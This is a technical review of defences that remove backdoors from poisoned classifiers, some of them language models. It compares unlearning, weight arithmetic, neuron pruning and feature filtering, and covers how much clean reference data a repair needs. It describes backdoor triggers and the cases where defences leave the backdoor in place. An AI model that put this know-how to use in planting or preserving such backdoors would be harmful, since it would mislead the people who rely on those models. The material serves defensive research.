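The cause is visible in the gradient. A classifier gives each class k a score z_k, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities p_k. For a triggered sample with target class t, the derivatives of the loss are

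∂L/∂z_t = p_t − 1, and ∂L/∂z_k = p_k for every other class k.

Gradient ascent therefore lowers the target's logit and raises every other logit in proportion to that class's current probability. The formula does not use the correct label. The most probable of the other classes gains the most, so its lead over the rest grows.

Suppose a classifier has the classes "stop", "yield" and "speed limit", and the attacker's target is "speed limit". For simplicity, each step adds the gradient directly to the three logits with a step size of 1. The table shows these steps for one stop sign with the trigger.

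| Step | Speed limit | Yield | Stop (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.04 |

"Yield" starts slightly more probable than "stop" and ends with almost all the probability. The correct class is never the most probable, so stopping earlier would not have helped. Real training may not follow this path, because it changes weights that many images share and also uses the clean samples. The ascent term still pushes in the same direction.

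Now suppose that the test set has 100 images of each sign and that unlearning has shifted the trigger completely to "yield".

| Measure | Before unlearning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Label given to every triggered image | Speed limit | Yield |
| ASR for "speed limit" (200 images of other signs) | 100% | 0% |
| ASR for "yield" (200 images of other signs) | 0% | 100% |
| Robust accuracy on all 300 triggered images | 33% | 33% |

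ACC could stay at 95% throughout, because no clean image contains the trigger. Judged by ACC and the original ASR, the repair looks perfect. But an attacker who adds the square to a stop sign can still make the model misread it, though they can no longer choose the label. The failure shows up in robust accuracy, which stays at 33%.

The problem is easier to miss when there are only two classes. If the attacker's trigger makes the model classify negative film reviews as "positive", gradient ascent can only push its predictions towards "negative", which is the correct label. But the model may now label positive reviews "negative" when they contain the trigger. An ASR computed only on negative reviews would not measure this error, so Zhao and colleagues add the trigger to test samples from every class.

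The two-class case also shows why gradient ascent overshoots. Ordinary training on the correct label "negative" changes the logits in proportion to the probability of "positive", so the changes shrink as the model improves. Gradient ascent on "positive" changes the logits in proportion to the probability of "negative", so the changes start small and are largest once the backdoor is gone.

### Robust Gradient Ascent

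Zhao and colleagues' remedy, Robust Gradient Ascent (RGA), reduces the strength of the ascent as unlearning proceeds. In outline, it minimises

L_clean − w · L_forget + (a penalty for moving far from the clean base model),

where w is a dynamic weight that decays during training. The decay keeps the forget loss from growing without limit. The clean samples again only preserve accuracy. The last term limits the drift of the weights, which leaves less room for a strong new association between the trigger and another class. In the road-sign example, a weaker push would not have made "stop" the winner, so the method must rely on its other two terms to recover correct labels.

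Zhao and colleagues tested RGA on three language models, BERT, DistilBERT and Llama 2 7B, used as text classifiers. Their triggers were the rare word "mn", a fixed sentence such as "I watch this 3D movie", and an unusual sentence structure. They report that RGA largely removed the backdoors across these attacks while accuracy remained high.

Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026) give a more detailed comparison in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*. They used similar attacks on three text datasets and five language models, for 45 settings in all. In each setting, they compared their own method with the strongest of three others: plain gradient ascent, RGA, and negative preference optimisation (NPO), which treats the attacker's output as an answer to avoid. RGA was the strongest of the three in 38 settings, NPO in seven, and plain gradient ascent in none.

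The comparison used a model retrained from scratch on clean data as its standard. In 37 of RGA's 38 settings, its robust accuracy was within about five percentage points of the retrained model's. The exception was Mistral 7B on news topics with the sentence-structure trigger, where RGA reached 45.92% and retraining reached 78.50%.

### Making clean and triggered inputs agree

Chapagain and colleagues replace gradient ascent with a contrastive method, Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning (TICU). It trains the model to respond to a text with the trigger as it responds to the same text without it. For a clean input x and its triggered copy x′, let p and q be the two sets of class probabilities, and h and h′ the model's internal representations. The method minimises

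L_clean + λ₁ [KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p)] + λ₂ [1 − cos(h, h′)] + λ₃ ‖θ − θ_b‖².

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are equal. The cosine term aligns the two representations, and the last term keeps the weights θ near those of the backdoored model, θ_b.

A shifted trigger gives a high loss under this objective. Suppose the model gives a clean stop sign probabilities of 0.95 for "stop", 0.03 for "yield" and 0.02 for "speed limit". After ten steps of ascent in the earlier example, the corresponding probabilities for the triggered sign were 0.04, 0.93 and 0.03. The sum of the two KL terms is about 5.9, and it falls to zero only if the model gives both versions the same probabilities. The clean copy supplies the correct label, because the model already classifies it correctly.

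A standard inequality also limits the remaining effect of the trigger. If KL(p‖q) is at most ε, the trigger can change the total probability of any group of classes by at most √(ε/2). For example, a divergence of 0.02 allows a change of at most 0.10. Chapagain and colleagues note that this does not guarantee removal, because training reduces the divergence only for the triggers it uses.

The clean samples are used both to carry the trigger and to preserve accuracy. To find the trigger, Chapagain and colleagues cluster the training data, look for small, compact groups of suspected poisoned samples, and extract overrepresented words, phrases or sentence structures. Their defender therefore needs the poisoned training set, whereas the image defences described so far are designed for defenders who lack it. They did not measure how accurately the clustering found the poisoned samples.

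In 30 of the 45 settings, TICU's robust accuracy was closer than the strongest competitor's to the retrained model's, but TICU did better on ASR in only 17. The table shows some of the contrasts.

| Model, task and trigger | Best competitor: ASR / robust accuracy | TICU: ASR / robust accuracy | Retraining: robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, film reviews, sentence structure | NPO: 5.96% / 66.89% | 19.96% / 79.35% | 78.99% |
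| BERT, film reviews, fixed phrase | RGA: 3.61% / 84.85% | 11.51% / 90.44% | 89.40% |
| Qwen2, film reviews, fixed phrase | RGA: 3.25% / 91.39% | 6.36% / 93.74% | 94.01% |
| Qwen2, hate speech, sentence structure | RGA: 46.93% / 74.02% | 56.96% / 70.95% | 74.00% |
| Mistral, news topics, sentence structure | RGA: 68.55% / 45.92% | 69.07% / 46.80% | 78.50% |

The Llama 2 result looks like trigger shifting. NPO's ASR is much lower than TICU's, but the model classifies far fewer triggered reviews correctly after NPO than after TICU. If half the test reviews belong to the target class, NPO's figures imply that the model mislabels about 60% of the triggered reviews in that class. NPO's robust accuracy had a standard deviation of about 14 points across the three training runs, so the average may reflect one or two bad runs.

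Retraining reaches only 79% in that setting because rewriting a review in an unusual structure makes it harder to classify even without a backdoor. A high ASR with this trigger therefore partly reflects ordinary classification error. With Mistral, however, both methods fall more than 30 points short of retraining, and most triggered texts still receive the attacker's label.

The penalty on weight changes mattered most. Without it, the attack success rate (ASR) rose from 9.33% to 40.93% in one test and from 47.55% to 89.54% in another. Chapagain and colleagues conclude that the penalty prevents trigger shifting, but ASR measures only how often inputs are assigned to the original target. The increase shows that the original backdoor remained stronger without the penalty, but it is weak evidence about shifts to other classes.

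### TBAR

In TBAR, short for Trigger removal by Backdoor Arithmetic, the defender first makes the backdoor stronger. Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, start with the backdoored weights θ_b and fine-tune them on triggered images with the attacker's labels. This gives new weights θ_{b+t}. The difference is an estimate of the weight change that produces the backdoor:

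τ = θ_{b+t} − θ_b.

They then subtract a multiple of it from the original weights:

θ_new = θ_b − ατ.

For example, a linear model might have weights w = (1, 5), where the second weight responds to the trigger. Fine-tuning on the triggered point (−1, 1) with the target label +1 moves the weights in the direction (−1, 1). Subtracting five times this vector (α = 5) gives (6, 0), and the trigger no longer affects the output. Subtracting six times the vector (α = 6) gives (7, −1), and the trigger now pushes inputs towards the opposite class. Too large an α can therefore cause a shift much like that of gradient ascent.

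If fine-tuning takes a single gradient step, TBAR and gradient ascent are identical, because subtracting a step that lowers the loss is the same as taking a step that raises it. Over longer training, they differ. In TBAR, fine-tuning on the attacker's labels slows as the loss approaches zero, and the defender then moves the weights along one fixed line. Gradient ascent recomputes its direction at every step while the loss grows. *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related method for unlearning in general, which extrapolates from the model instead of using gradient ascent, because ascent can severely damage performance on other tasks.

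Subtracting the backdoor's weight change preserves accuracy only if that change has little effect on clean inputs. Abdelraheem and colleagues tested for this property, which they call weight disentanglement, in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They separated the total weight change since pre-training into a trigger part and a remainder, and found that the trigger part mostly affected triggered inputs and the remainder mostly affected clean ones. On three image datasets with 3% of the training data poisoned, they used 2,000 triggered images to estimate the backdoor's weight change. TBAR reduced the attack success rate of BadNets, Blended and WaNet from over 91% to below 2%, and the models kept about 95% to 99% of their accuracy.

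The vector also worked across datasets when the trigger stayed the same. A vector from a model trained on ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes of photographs, reduced the ASR of BadNets on a CIFAR-100 model from 99.93% to 0.02%. For Blended with a different target class on SUN397, a set of scene photographs, ASR fell from 99.85% to 5.08%, but ACC also fell, from 74.81% to 62.91%.

### Known and reconstructed triggers on CLIP

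In larger tests, Abdelraheem and colleagues planted backdoors in whole CLIP models using 500,000 pairs of images and captions. One group of repairs used 1,500 samples with the real trigger. Another used only clean images and a trigger reconstructed with DECREE, which searches for a small pattern that makes the model represent all images in nearly the same way. The defender adds this pattern to the clean images and treats the class the model then predicts as the backdoor's target.

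The table gives the results for the smaller CLIP model, with ACC before ASR.

| Attack | Before repair | Gradient ascent, real trigger | TBAR, real trigger | Gradient ascent, reconstructed trigger | TBAR, reconstructed trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 61.69% / 84.48% | 59.89% / 7.95% | 59.28% / 0.38% | 60.41% / 8.30% | 60.29% / 0.33% |
| Blended | 61.39% / 99.67% | 59.92% / 0.01% | 60.46% / 0.09% | 56.92% / 76.40% | 55.56% / 0.90% |
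| WaNet | 61.32% / 93.12% | 58.71% / 0.04% | 60.14% / 0.05% | 60.22% / 35.67% | 56.85% / 0.64% |

With the real trigger, gradient ascent was nearly as good as TBAR. With a reconstructed trigger, it left much of the Blended and WaNet backdoors in place, while TBAR removed almost all of both but lowered ACC by four to six points. CleanCLIP, which fine-tunes on 100,000 clean samples, also brought the ASR of these attacks below 5%, but its ACC was only about 51%.

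Reconstruction worked less well on the larger CLIP model, where TBAR left an ASR of 15.28% for BadNets. Reconstruction does not help against BadCLIP, which uses a patch optimised for CLIP, because DECREE fails to detect that backdoor. With the real trigger, TBAR reduced BadCLIP's ASR on the larger model from 99.97% to 0.14%.

A defender who increases α only until a reconstructed trigger stops working could leave part of the backdoor in place. Abdelraheem and colleagues noticed that the real trigger's ASR kept falling after the reconstructed trigger's ASR had reached zero, so they kept increasing α, typically for ten more steps, unless ACC fell below a set limit. Their main results omit robust accuracy, so they do not rule out trigger shifting. Subtraction, like gradient ascent, moves the model away from the attacker's answer without training it toward the correct one.

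These results are more favourable than those of Pawelczyk and colleagues, who reported in 2024 that existing unlearning methods fail to remove the effects of data poisoning from deep learning models. According to Abdelraheem and colleagues, the earlier tests found gradient ascent and its variants inadequate against backdoors in smaller models. They suggest that large pre-trained models keep the backdoor more separate from clean behaviour, which would help both gradient ascent and TBAR.

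Differences in when training stopped may also explain part of the disagreement. In the CLIP tests, one or two passes of gradient ascent through the forget set could match TBAR, but further training often sharply reduced ACC. A defender who cannot measure the ASR could easily miss such a short interval. TBAR was more stable, but the evidence for it comes mostly from large pre-trained models and does not overturn the earlier finding for small classifiers.

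### Finding suspect neurons with clean samples

Gradient ascent can also serve as a diagnostic tool. Min, Pham and Sun (2024), in *Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples*, apply it to clean samples, deliberately making the model worse at its ordinary task. They expect the weights involved in the backdoor to change most in the process. Their method, ULRL (for "unlearn and relearn"), needs no triggered samples and has four steps:

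1. Save the weights of the final layer, then raise the loss on the clean samples until the model classifies them little better than by guessing.
2. Measure how much each final-layer weight has changed, and flag neurons whose changes deviate strongly from the median.
3. Restore the original weights, which undoes the damage.
4. Reinitialise the weights of the flagged neurons and fine-tune them on the clean samples, with a penalty if their new weights point in a similar direction to the old ones.

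Min and colleagues use the clean samples first to locate the suspect neurons and then to restore accuracy. Unlike plain fine-tuning, their method includes a penalty based on cosine similarity, which is 1 for weight vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. They aim for opposite directions, so that the features that used to activate a suspect neuron now suppress it.

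In the CIFAR-10 example, the final layer has ten neurons with 512 incoming weights each. Each neuron produces the score for one class, so flagging a neuron also flags its class. This works better for a backdoor with a single target class than for an all-to-all attack.

Min and colleagues tested 12 kinds of backdoor and report better results than five other defences. The method still rests on a hypothesis about how backdoored networks react. The neuron for a class that is hard to recognise might also change a great deal, and resetting it would then reduce accuracy without removing a backdoor. Wu and Wang's pruning method uses a similar idea but measures how the network fails when its neurons are disturbed, instead of how its weights change.

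### Resetting features at inference

In *InstantForget* (Yu, 2026), the defender inspects the model's internal features for each new input and replaces those that look abnormal, leaving all the weights unchanged. This filter is useful when the defender may not alter the model, and it is easy to remove. However, the backdoor remains and works again as soon as the defender removes the filter.

Yu first tested a simpler edit that resembles TBAR but works on features. Given pairs of clean and triggered images, he estimated the directions in which the trigger moves the features and removed those directions. On CIFAR-10 this worked mainly for BadNets. It left an ASR of 68.3% for WaNet, 88.8% for Blended and 94.1% for SIG, even though the defender had the real trigger.

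An edit in the right direction must also be large enough to change which class has the highest logit. Suppose the target class's logit is 8 above that of the next class. If the edit lowers the target's logit by 5 and raises the next class's by 1, the target still leads by 2 and the prediction stays the same.

InstantForget uses clean samples to define normal features. It computes their mean μ and covariance Σ, and gives each new feature vector h the score

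s(h) = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ),

which is large for unusual combinations of features. The defender sets a threshold that a chosen share of clean validation samples exceed. If an input exceeds the threshold, the method replaces its features with

(1 − β)h + βM,

where M is the mean feature vector of clean samples outside the target class. The defender must therefore know or guess the target class. Yu used 2,000 clean images to estimate the statistics, a false-alarm rate of 10% and β = 1, and reports an average ASR of 7.1% over four attacks on CIFAR-10.

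With β = 1, the formula gives every flagged input the same features, so the model assigns them all the same label. A triggered dog and a triggered ship might both become "frog". The roughly 10% of clean inputs that are wrongly flagged also get this label. Because the method removes the attacker's label without restoring the correct one, it is closer to rejecting suspicious inputs than to repairing the model.

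The clean samples give a statistical guarantee only for false alarms. With 2,000 validation images and a 10% target, the true false-alarm rate is below about 13% with 95% confidence, if future clean inputs come from the same distribution. There is no similar bound on missed triggers, and Yu reports failures with WaNet and with two of the eight network types tested. He also used held-out triggered images to choose the settings, although a defender who adopts those settings needs only clean images.

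## How many reference samples are needed and how clean they must be

Defenders have tried to repair CIFAR-10 models with between two and 5,000 reference samples. A small set is easier to collect, and a person can check it by hand, but it provides less data for the search and the retraining. The defender cannot measure the ASR, so they need to know beforehand how small a set they can rely on.

### Scarcity can lower accuracy or leave the backdoor in place

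In 2021, Zeng and colleagues varied the number of reference samples used to remove one backdoor, the Trojan watermark, from a small network trained on CIFAR-10. Before any defence, the model had a clean accuracy (ACC) of 84.92% and an attack success rate (ASR) of 99.96%. The table gives ACC before ASR, and its row for 5,000 samples comes from their main experiment. DeepInspect trains a generator to produce triggers, and Fine-pruning removes neurons and then fine-tunes the rest of the network.

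| Reference samples | Neural Cleanse | DeepInspect | Neural Attention Distillation | Fine-pruning | I-BAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 81.76% / 6.02% | 82.88% / 7.24% | 56.84% / 0.82% | 81.64% / 99.88% | 83.58% / 3.42% |
| 2,500 | 78.39% / 6.53% | 80.63% / 10.07% | 46.80% / 7.12% | 81.36% / 99.58% | 82.21% / 6.96% |
| 500 | 78.24% / 25.66% | 80.17% / 1.14% | 38.50% / 9.08% | 78.10% / 85.68% | 80.07% / 5.20% |
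| 100 | 84.10% / 99.92% | 69.51% / 1.12% | 36.14% / 5.76% | 73.00% / 97.80% | 76.90% / 4.00% |

With 100 samples, I-BAU still removed the backdoor but lost eight points of ACC. Neural Cleanse lost less than one point but left the backdoor fully working, perhaps because its search settled on the wrong class or pattern. Having too few samples can therefore either lower ACC or leave the backdoor in place, and a defender who can measure only ACC would choose the model that is still backdoored.

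Zeng and colleagues conclude that every method except I-BAU fails at 100 samples. In their main comparison, they count a result as a failure if ACC falls by more than 10 points or the ASR stays above 20%. DeepInspect removed the backdoor at least as well as I-BAU but lost 15 points of ACC, while I-BAU lost eight, so only I-BAU passes by this standard. Both would fail if the limit on ACC loss were below eight points.

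I-BAU's ASR may have stayed low because the information about the trigger is in the model's weights. In the earlier example with two weights, the search found the trigger direction from two clean points, neither of which contained the trigger. Retraining uses the clean samples mainly to determine which behaviour to preserve, and ten pictures per class are too few to do this well. This explanation fits the figures, but they come from a single trigger and a single small network.

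### The guarantee from I-BAU's error bounds

Zeng and colleagues also asked how well a repair learned on n reference samples carries over to new samples from the same distribution. For a linear classifier, they state that the following holds with probability at least 1 − ξ:

Pr[a new sample with δ added is misclassified] ≤ R̂_γ + 2C_θ(χ + C)/√n + 3√(ln(1/ξ)/(2n)).

The left side counts every wrong label, not only the attacker's. On the right:

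- R̂_γ is the share of reference samples that, with the pattern added, the model misclassifies or gets right by a margin of no more than γ.
- 2C_θ(χ + C)/√n reflects how closely a classifier could fit the particular samples it was given. C_θ limits the size of the weights, χ the size of the inputs and C the size of the pattern.
- 3√(ln(1/ξ)/(2n)) allows for an unlucky draw of samples. A smaller ξ means more confidence and a larger term.

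For 95% confidence (ξ = 0.05), the last term is about 0.37 for 100 samples, 0.16 for 500 and 0.05 for 5,000. With 100 samples, the bound would allow an error rate of about 37% even if the other two terms were zero.

The middle term is usually far from zero. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so if these run from 0 to 1, an all-white image has a norm of about 55. With C = 10 and C_θ = 1, the middle term is about 13 for 100 samples and 1.9 for 5,000. The bound is on a probability, which cannot exceed 1, so it rules nothing out in either case. Smaller weights would reduce the term but also shrink the margins, which would raise R̂_γ. The proof also appears to omit a factor of 1/γ, and including it would loosen the bound further for any margin below 1.

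The bound therefore does not explain I-BAU's good result with 100 samples, but it is more useful for comparing methods. Zeng and colleagues note that the corresponding bound for adversarial training has an extra factor of √d in this term, where d is the number of input values (√d is about 55 for CIFAR-10). So a defence that searches for one shared pattern should need fewer samples than one that perturbs each sample separately.

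They derive a second bound for neural networks and conclude that it too improves as n grows. As stated, it does not. Its main term contains ln(n) · (‖X‖ + √n)/n, where ‖X‖ is the norm of the whole reference set, and this part falls at best like ln(n)/√n. But the term also contains the factor

a₁ = a₀(1 + m₁√n · C),

where a₀ limits the first layer's weights and m₁ is that layer's number of outputs. This factor grows like √n and cancels the gain, so the bound slowly rises with more samples.

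Their measurements are better evidence. They repaired a ResNet-18 with I-BAU and compared its error on the reference samples with its error on test samples, using the real trigger. The average gap over five runs fell from 1.67 percentage points with 500 samples to 0.71 with 2,500 and 0.35 with 5,000. The gap at 500 samples was about a tenth of the linear bound's last term alone.

Both bounds also assume that the defender draws the samples independently from the same distribution as the model's clean training data. A poisoned image violates this assumption, and so does a set of images picked by hand because they looked typical.

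### Five hundred samples against more attacks

In 2024, Min and colleagues tested their method ULRL and five others with reference data equal to 1% of the training set. On CIFAR-10 this is 500 images, or 50 per class. They used 12 attacks on a ResNet and 10 on a VGG network, with a poisoning ratio of 10% for most attacks. The table gives the average change in ACC, in percentage points, and the average ASR after repair. Reconstructive neuron pruning and feature shift tuning are later methods based on pruning and fine-tuning.

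| Method | ResNet: change in ACC / ASR | VGG: change in ACC / ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | +0.7 / 25% | +1.6 / 30% |
| I-BAU | −10.4 / 50% | −4.6 / 37% |
| Wu and Wang's pruning | −4.9 / 14% | −3.9 / 11% |
| Reconstructive neuron pruning | −9.6 / 7% | −6.4 / 10% |
| Feature shift tuning | +0.8 / 11% | +1.0 / 46% |
| ULRL | +0.7 / 1% | −1.9 / 13% |

I-BAU did far worse in Min and colleagues' test than in its own paper. With 500 samples, Zeng and colleagues had reduced the ASR of their Trojan watermark to 5.20%, while ACC fell by about five points. When Min and colleagues used I-BAU against a Trojan attack on the ResNet, ASR was still 98.22% and ACC fell by 25 points. The two studies used different triggers, networks and poisoning ratios, and I-BAU may need different settings for a larger network. More samples do not reliably solve the problem, since in 2026 Arazzi and Nocera gave I-BAU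 5% of the training set and still measured heavy losses of ACC.

Wu and Wang's pruning worked better against most attacks than its average suggests. On the ResNet, it brought the ASR of 10 of the 12 attacks below 6%. It failed against Blind, in which the attacker tampers with the loss calculation during training, and against a semantic backdoor that makes the model label green cars as frogs.

ULRL performs best overall on the ResNet. On the VGG network, both pruning methods left a slightly lower average ASR but lost more ACC. Min and colleagues chose ULRL's learning rate and penalty strength separately for each dataset and network. They report that raising the learning rate removed some persistent backdoors, but a defender who cannot measure the ASR would not know when to raise it.

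The researchers then varied the number of CIFAR-10 reference images for ULRL from 50 to 5,000. With 50 or 100, the method did not sufficiently reduce the ASR of several harder attacks, including WaNet and Input-aware. They suggest that so few images do not reliably reveal which neurons carry the backdoor. Results improved clearly at 250 images and were best between 500 and 1,000. The label-consistent attack, for example, still had an ASR of 11.56% on the ResNet with 500 images but was removed with 1,000.

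The results fluctuated beyond 2,500 images, and the gains against some attacks levelled off at 5,000. This does not necessarily mean that extra clean data is harmful, because the amount of training may have increased too. Min and colleagues fine-tune for 20 passes in batches of 256. If they kept this schedule throughout, 500 images gave 40 updates and 5,000 gave 400.

### Repairs with a handful of samples

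Hsieh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks using Activation-Guided Model Editing*, report success with as few as four samples. Their method needs no gradients. The defender runs the reference samples through the model, averages the activations in the later half of its layers, and multiplies the weights there by

1 − 0.5z,

where z is the number of standard deviations by which an activation lies above its layer's mean. An average activation leaves the weight unchanged. At z = 2 the weight becomes zero, and at z = 3 it changes sign and halves in size. If the defender knows the trigger, they add it to the samples first. Otherwise they use the clean samples as they are.

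The main test used a CIFAR-10 model with a backdoor that made it predict "bird" when an image contained a white square. The model had an accuracy (ACC) of 70.5% and an attack success rate (ASR) of 94.53%. The table shows some of the results before any further repair, averaged over three runs.

| Samples | Trigger known: ACC / ASR / accuracy on birds | Trigger unknown: ACC / ASR / accuracy on birds |
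|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63.9% / 0.0% / 0.0% | 61.1% / 24.6% / 6.5% |
| 4 | 65.2% / 0.0% / 0.0% | 60.8% / 0.9% / 0.0% |
| 32 | 65.5% / 0.0% / 0.0% | 63.8% / 9.3% / 0.1% |
| 512 | 65.5% / 0.0% / 0.0% | 59.2% / 0.3% / 0.1% |
| 5,000 | 64.6% / 0.0% / 0.0% | 61.4% / 10.5% / 6.8% |

The number of samples makes almost no difference when the trigger is known. Results show no clear trend with an unknown trigger either, and they varied widely between runs. Hsieh and colleagues recommend at least four samples because the attack success rate (ASR) remained much higher with two.

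The accuracy on birds shows that the ASR is so low because the edited model has almost stopped predicting "bird", with or without the white square. This lowers ACC by only about five points when the trigger is known, because birds make up a tenth of the test set. A model that Hsieh and colleagues retrained on clean data recognised 60.55% of birds and had an ASR of 4.03% from ordinary errors, so an ASR of zero is lower than a clean model would achieve. Their combined score, which multiplies the relative fall in ASR by the ACC relative to retraining, does not include the lost accuracy on birds and gives the edited model about 93 out of 100.

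Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge the problem and add an optional repair, a short round of fine-tuning on the reference data. With an unknown trigger and the default 512 samples, this raised the accuracy on birds from 0.14% to 55.02%, but also raised the ASR from 0.3% to 23.09%. On a VGG16 network, the ASR went from zero to 92.17%. The fine-tuning used only clean images, so it cannot have retaught the model the trigger. The edit had hidden most of the VGG16 backdoor by removing its target class. Four samples are therefore enough to disable a class, but this experiment does not show that they can remove a backdoor.

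Some of ULRL's results deserve the same check. On Tiny ImageNet, Min and colleagues report an ASR of 0.00% for the ResNet against all nine attacks they ran. Even without a backdoor, a model that misclassifies 45% of the images, with its errors spread evenly, would assign about 0.2% of triggered images to the target class. A score of zero suggests either that the trigger now pushes images away from that class, which is plausible because ULRL is designed to reverse the weights of suspect neurons, or that the model has almost stopped predicting the class. Losing one class out of 200 lowers ACC by at most half a point, so ACC would not reveal it. Measuring accuracy on the target class with and without the trigger would distinguish these cases.

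The average gain in ACC on that dataset, 4.57 points, is also misleading because it comes from one attack. That attack had reduced the original model's ACC to 2.04%, and ULRL restored it. Over the other eight attacks, ULRL lowered ACC by an average of 1.7 points.

### Changing fewer numbers

In *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2023) argue that scarce data is harmful mainly because fine-tuning adjusts millions of weights at once. Their method, BNA, leaves the trained weights unchanged. It adds a reconstructed trigger to the reference samples and compares each neuron's activations with and without it. It then shifts and rescales the activations of triggered inputs until the two distributions match. In a network with normalisation layers, this takes two numbers per neuron, or about 9,600 for a ResNet-18 by Wu and Wang's count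 of neurons.

BNA also limits the damage from a poor repair. The defender uses the adjusted copy only when the original model predicts a suspected target class, and otherwise keeps the original prediction. On CIFAR-10 with one suspected class, the original model predicts that class for about a tenth of clean images. Even if the adjusted copy misclassified all of them, ACC could fall by no more than about ten points.

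The argument about the number of weights is only partly convincing. In tests by Min and colleagues, Wu and Wang's pruning, which makes one decision per neuron, coped better with 500 images than I-BAU did. But ULRL, which fine-tunes all the weights, lost less ACC than either. BNA also needs a reconstructed trigger. Li and colleagues, who gave their defender 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, obtain it with searches such as Neural Cleanse's, which led to no repair with 100 samples.

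### Poisoned samples in the reference data

All these experiments used clean reference samples. A defender who has only the suspect training set may have to draw the samples from it, and a larger reference set is more likely to include poisoned ones. Turner and colleagues planted a backdoor in CIFAR-10 with about 75 poisoned images among 50,000. The table shows what a random draw from such a training set would contain.

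| Images drawn | Expected number of poisoned images | Chance of drawing none |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.15 | 86% |
| 500 | 0.75 | 47% |
| 2,500 | 3.75 | 2% |

At a poisoning ratio of 10%, even 100 images would include about ten poisoned ones. Hsieh and colleagues therefore argue for small sets, because a defender can pick a few clean samples by hand. Manual checks work best for wrong labels and visible patches, but the SIG attack uses neither. In the semantic backdoor, a poisoned sample is a green car labelled "frog", which looks like an ordinary labelling mistake.

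A few poisoned samples among hundreds of clean ones may be harmless, at least for a simple classifier. Suppose the defender has reconstructed the trigger exactly and stamps it on 99 stop signs labelled "stop". One poisoned sign has the same trigger but is labelled "speed limit". A classifier that cannot tell these signs apart will learn to give "speed limit" a probability of 1%, so the backdoor is gone.

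If the reconstructed trigger is inexact, however, as it was for the Trojan triggers in the tests of Neural Cleanse, a large network can learn to ignore it while still responding to the real trigger. The real trigger appears only in the poisoned sample, always with the attacker's label. Plain fine-tuning has the same weakness, because none of its clean samples contain the trigger.

*Meta-Sift* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2023) tested five defences that rely on a clean set and found that their performance fell sharply when less than 1% of that set was poisoned, which is fewer than five images in a set of 500. The paper also tested automated tools and human inspection for choosing clean samples. Neither was precise enough, and many of the selections were worse than random ones.

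### Selecting a clean subset

*Meta-Sift* also proposes a way to find clean samples inside a poisoned training set, based on how a model trained on one part of the data performs on the rest. A model trained only on clean road signs hasn't learned to associate a yellow square with the label "speed limit", so it has a high loss on a stop sign that has the square and is labeled "speed limit". If the training part includes poisoned signs, the model learns the association and has a low loss on the remaining poisoned signs. The method therefore searches for a split where the model has a low loss on the selected part and a high loss on the rest.

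Testing every possible split would require too many training runs, so *Meta-Sift* gives each sample an adjustable weight and, like I-BAU, solves two linked problems. The inner problem is to train a model on the weighted samples, and the outer one is to change the weights to increase the model's loss on the samples left out. *Meta-Sift* reports that every selected sample was clean under a wide range of attacks, and that the selected sets were large enough for existing defences to work.

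The defender needs to find only some of the clean samples. A method that picks 500 images from a training set of 50,000 keeps only the 1% that look safest, so it can reject many clean images without harm. Selection is easier when the defence needs few samples.

The method requires the training set, which many defenders of a finished model do not have. Its signal should also be weaker for attacks such as SIG, because a model that has never seen the stripes may still classify the image correctly and so have a low loss on it. Clean but unusual images, such as a stop sign half hidden by snow, can have as high a loss as poisoned ones, and the selection may exclude both. The resulting reference data can be clean but easier and more uniform than the training data.

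## How closely reference data must match the training data

A defender without the original training images can photograph, download or generate others. These may contain no poisoned samples but still differ from the training images. In 2025, Wei and colleagues tried to repair the same backdoored models with reference data from several sources. Images unlike the training data mostly reduced accuracy, while images from the training set preserved accuracy but could leave the backdoor in place.

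### Five sources of clean images

For CIFAR-10, Wei and colleagues compared five kinds of reference data:

- Seen data are clean images that the model trained on.
- Reserved data come from the same collection, but the model never trained on them. Wei and colleagues set aside 5% of the training set and trained the model on the other 95%.
- Brightness-changed data imitate photographs taken in different lighting. Wei and colleagues kept this kind of brightness change out of the model's training.
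- Synthetic data come from a generative model (not from the suspect model itself, which is another possible source).
- External data are ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes, shrunk to the size of CIFAR-10 images.

Seen and reserved images are in-distribution. Wei and colleagues count the other three kinds as out-of-distribution, although they concede that a good generator may produce images close to the original data. Most of the earlier papers they list tested their defences with seen or reserved images, so published results mostly come from the favourable case of in-distribution reference data.

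The seen images are also better than a real defender could expect. Wei and colleagues planted the backdoors themselves, so they could choose clean training images without error. A defender would have to filter a poisoned training set, for example with *Meta-Sift* or with the kind of data purification that *PAD-FT* (Xu, Gu and Sakurai, 2024) combines with fine-tuning.

### Changes in appearance and in label meaning

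Reference data can differ from the training data in how the images look or in what the labels mean. The distribution of labelled images factors into

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x),

where P(x) describes which images occur and P(y | x) describes which label goes with an image. A darker photograph of a ship still shows a ship, so a change in brightness alters P(x) and leaves P(y | x) alone.

External reference data can follow different labeling rules from the training data. Suppose the model's training set used "truck" only for heavy lorries, but the external collection also includes pickups under "truck". The model may classify a pickup as "automobile", which is consistent with its training labels. Fine-tuning treats this answer as an error and moves the boundary between the two classes, so the model then misclassifies some cars in the original test set.

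Wei and colleagues use the term "semantic shift" for brightness-changed, synthetic and external data alike, and their comparison doesn't separate the effect of labeling differences from the effect of differences in the images' appearance. Researchers could do so by having people relabel the external images according to CIFAR-10's rules and then repeating the repair. If this restored most of the lost accuracy, the labels would be the cause of the loss; otherwise, the cause would be the images' appearance.

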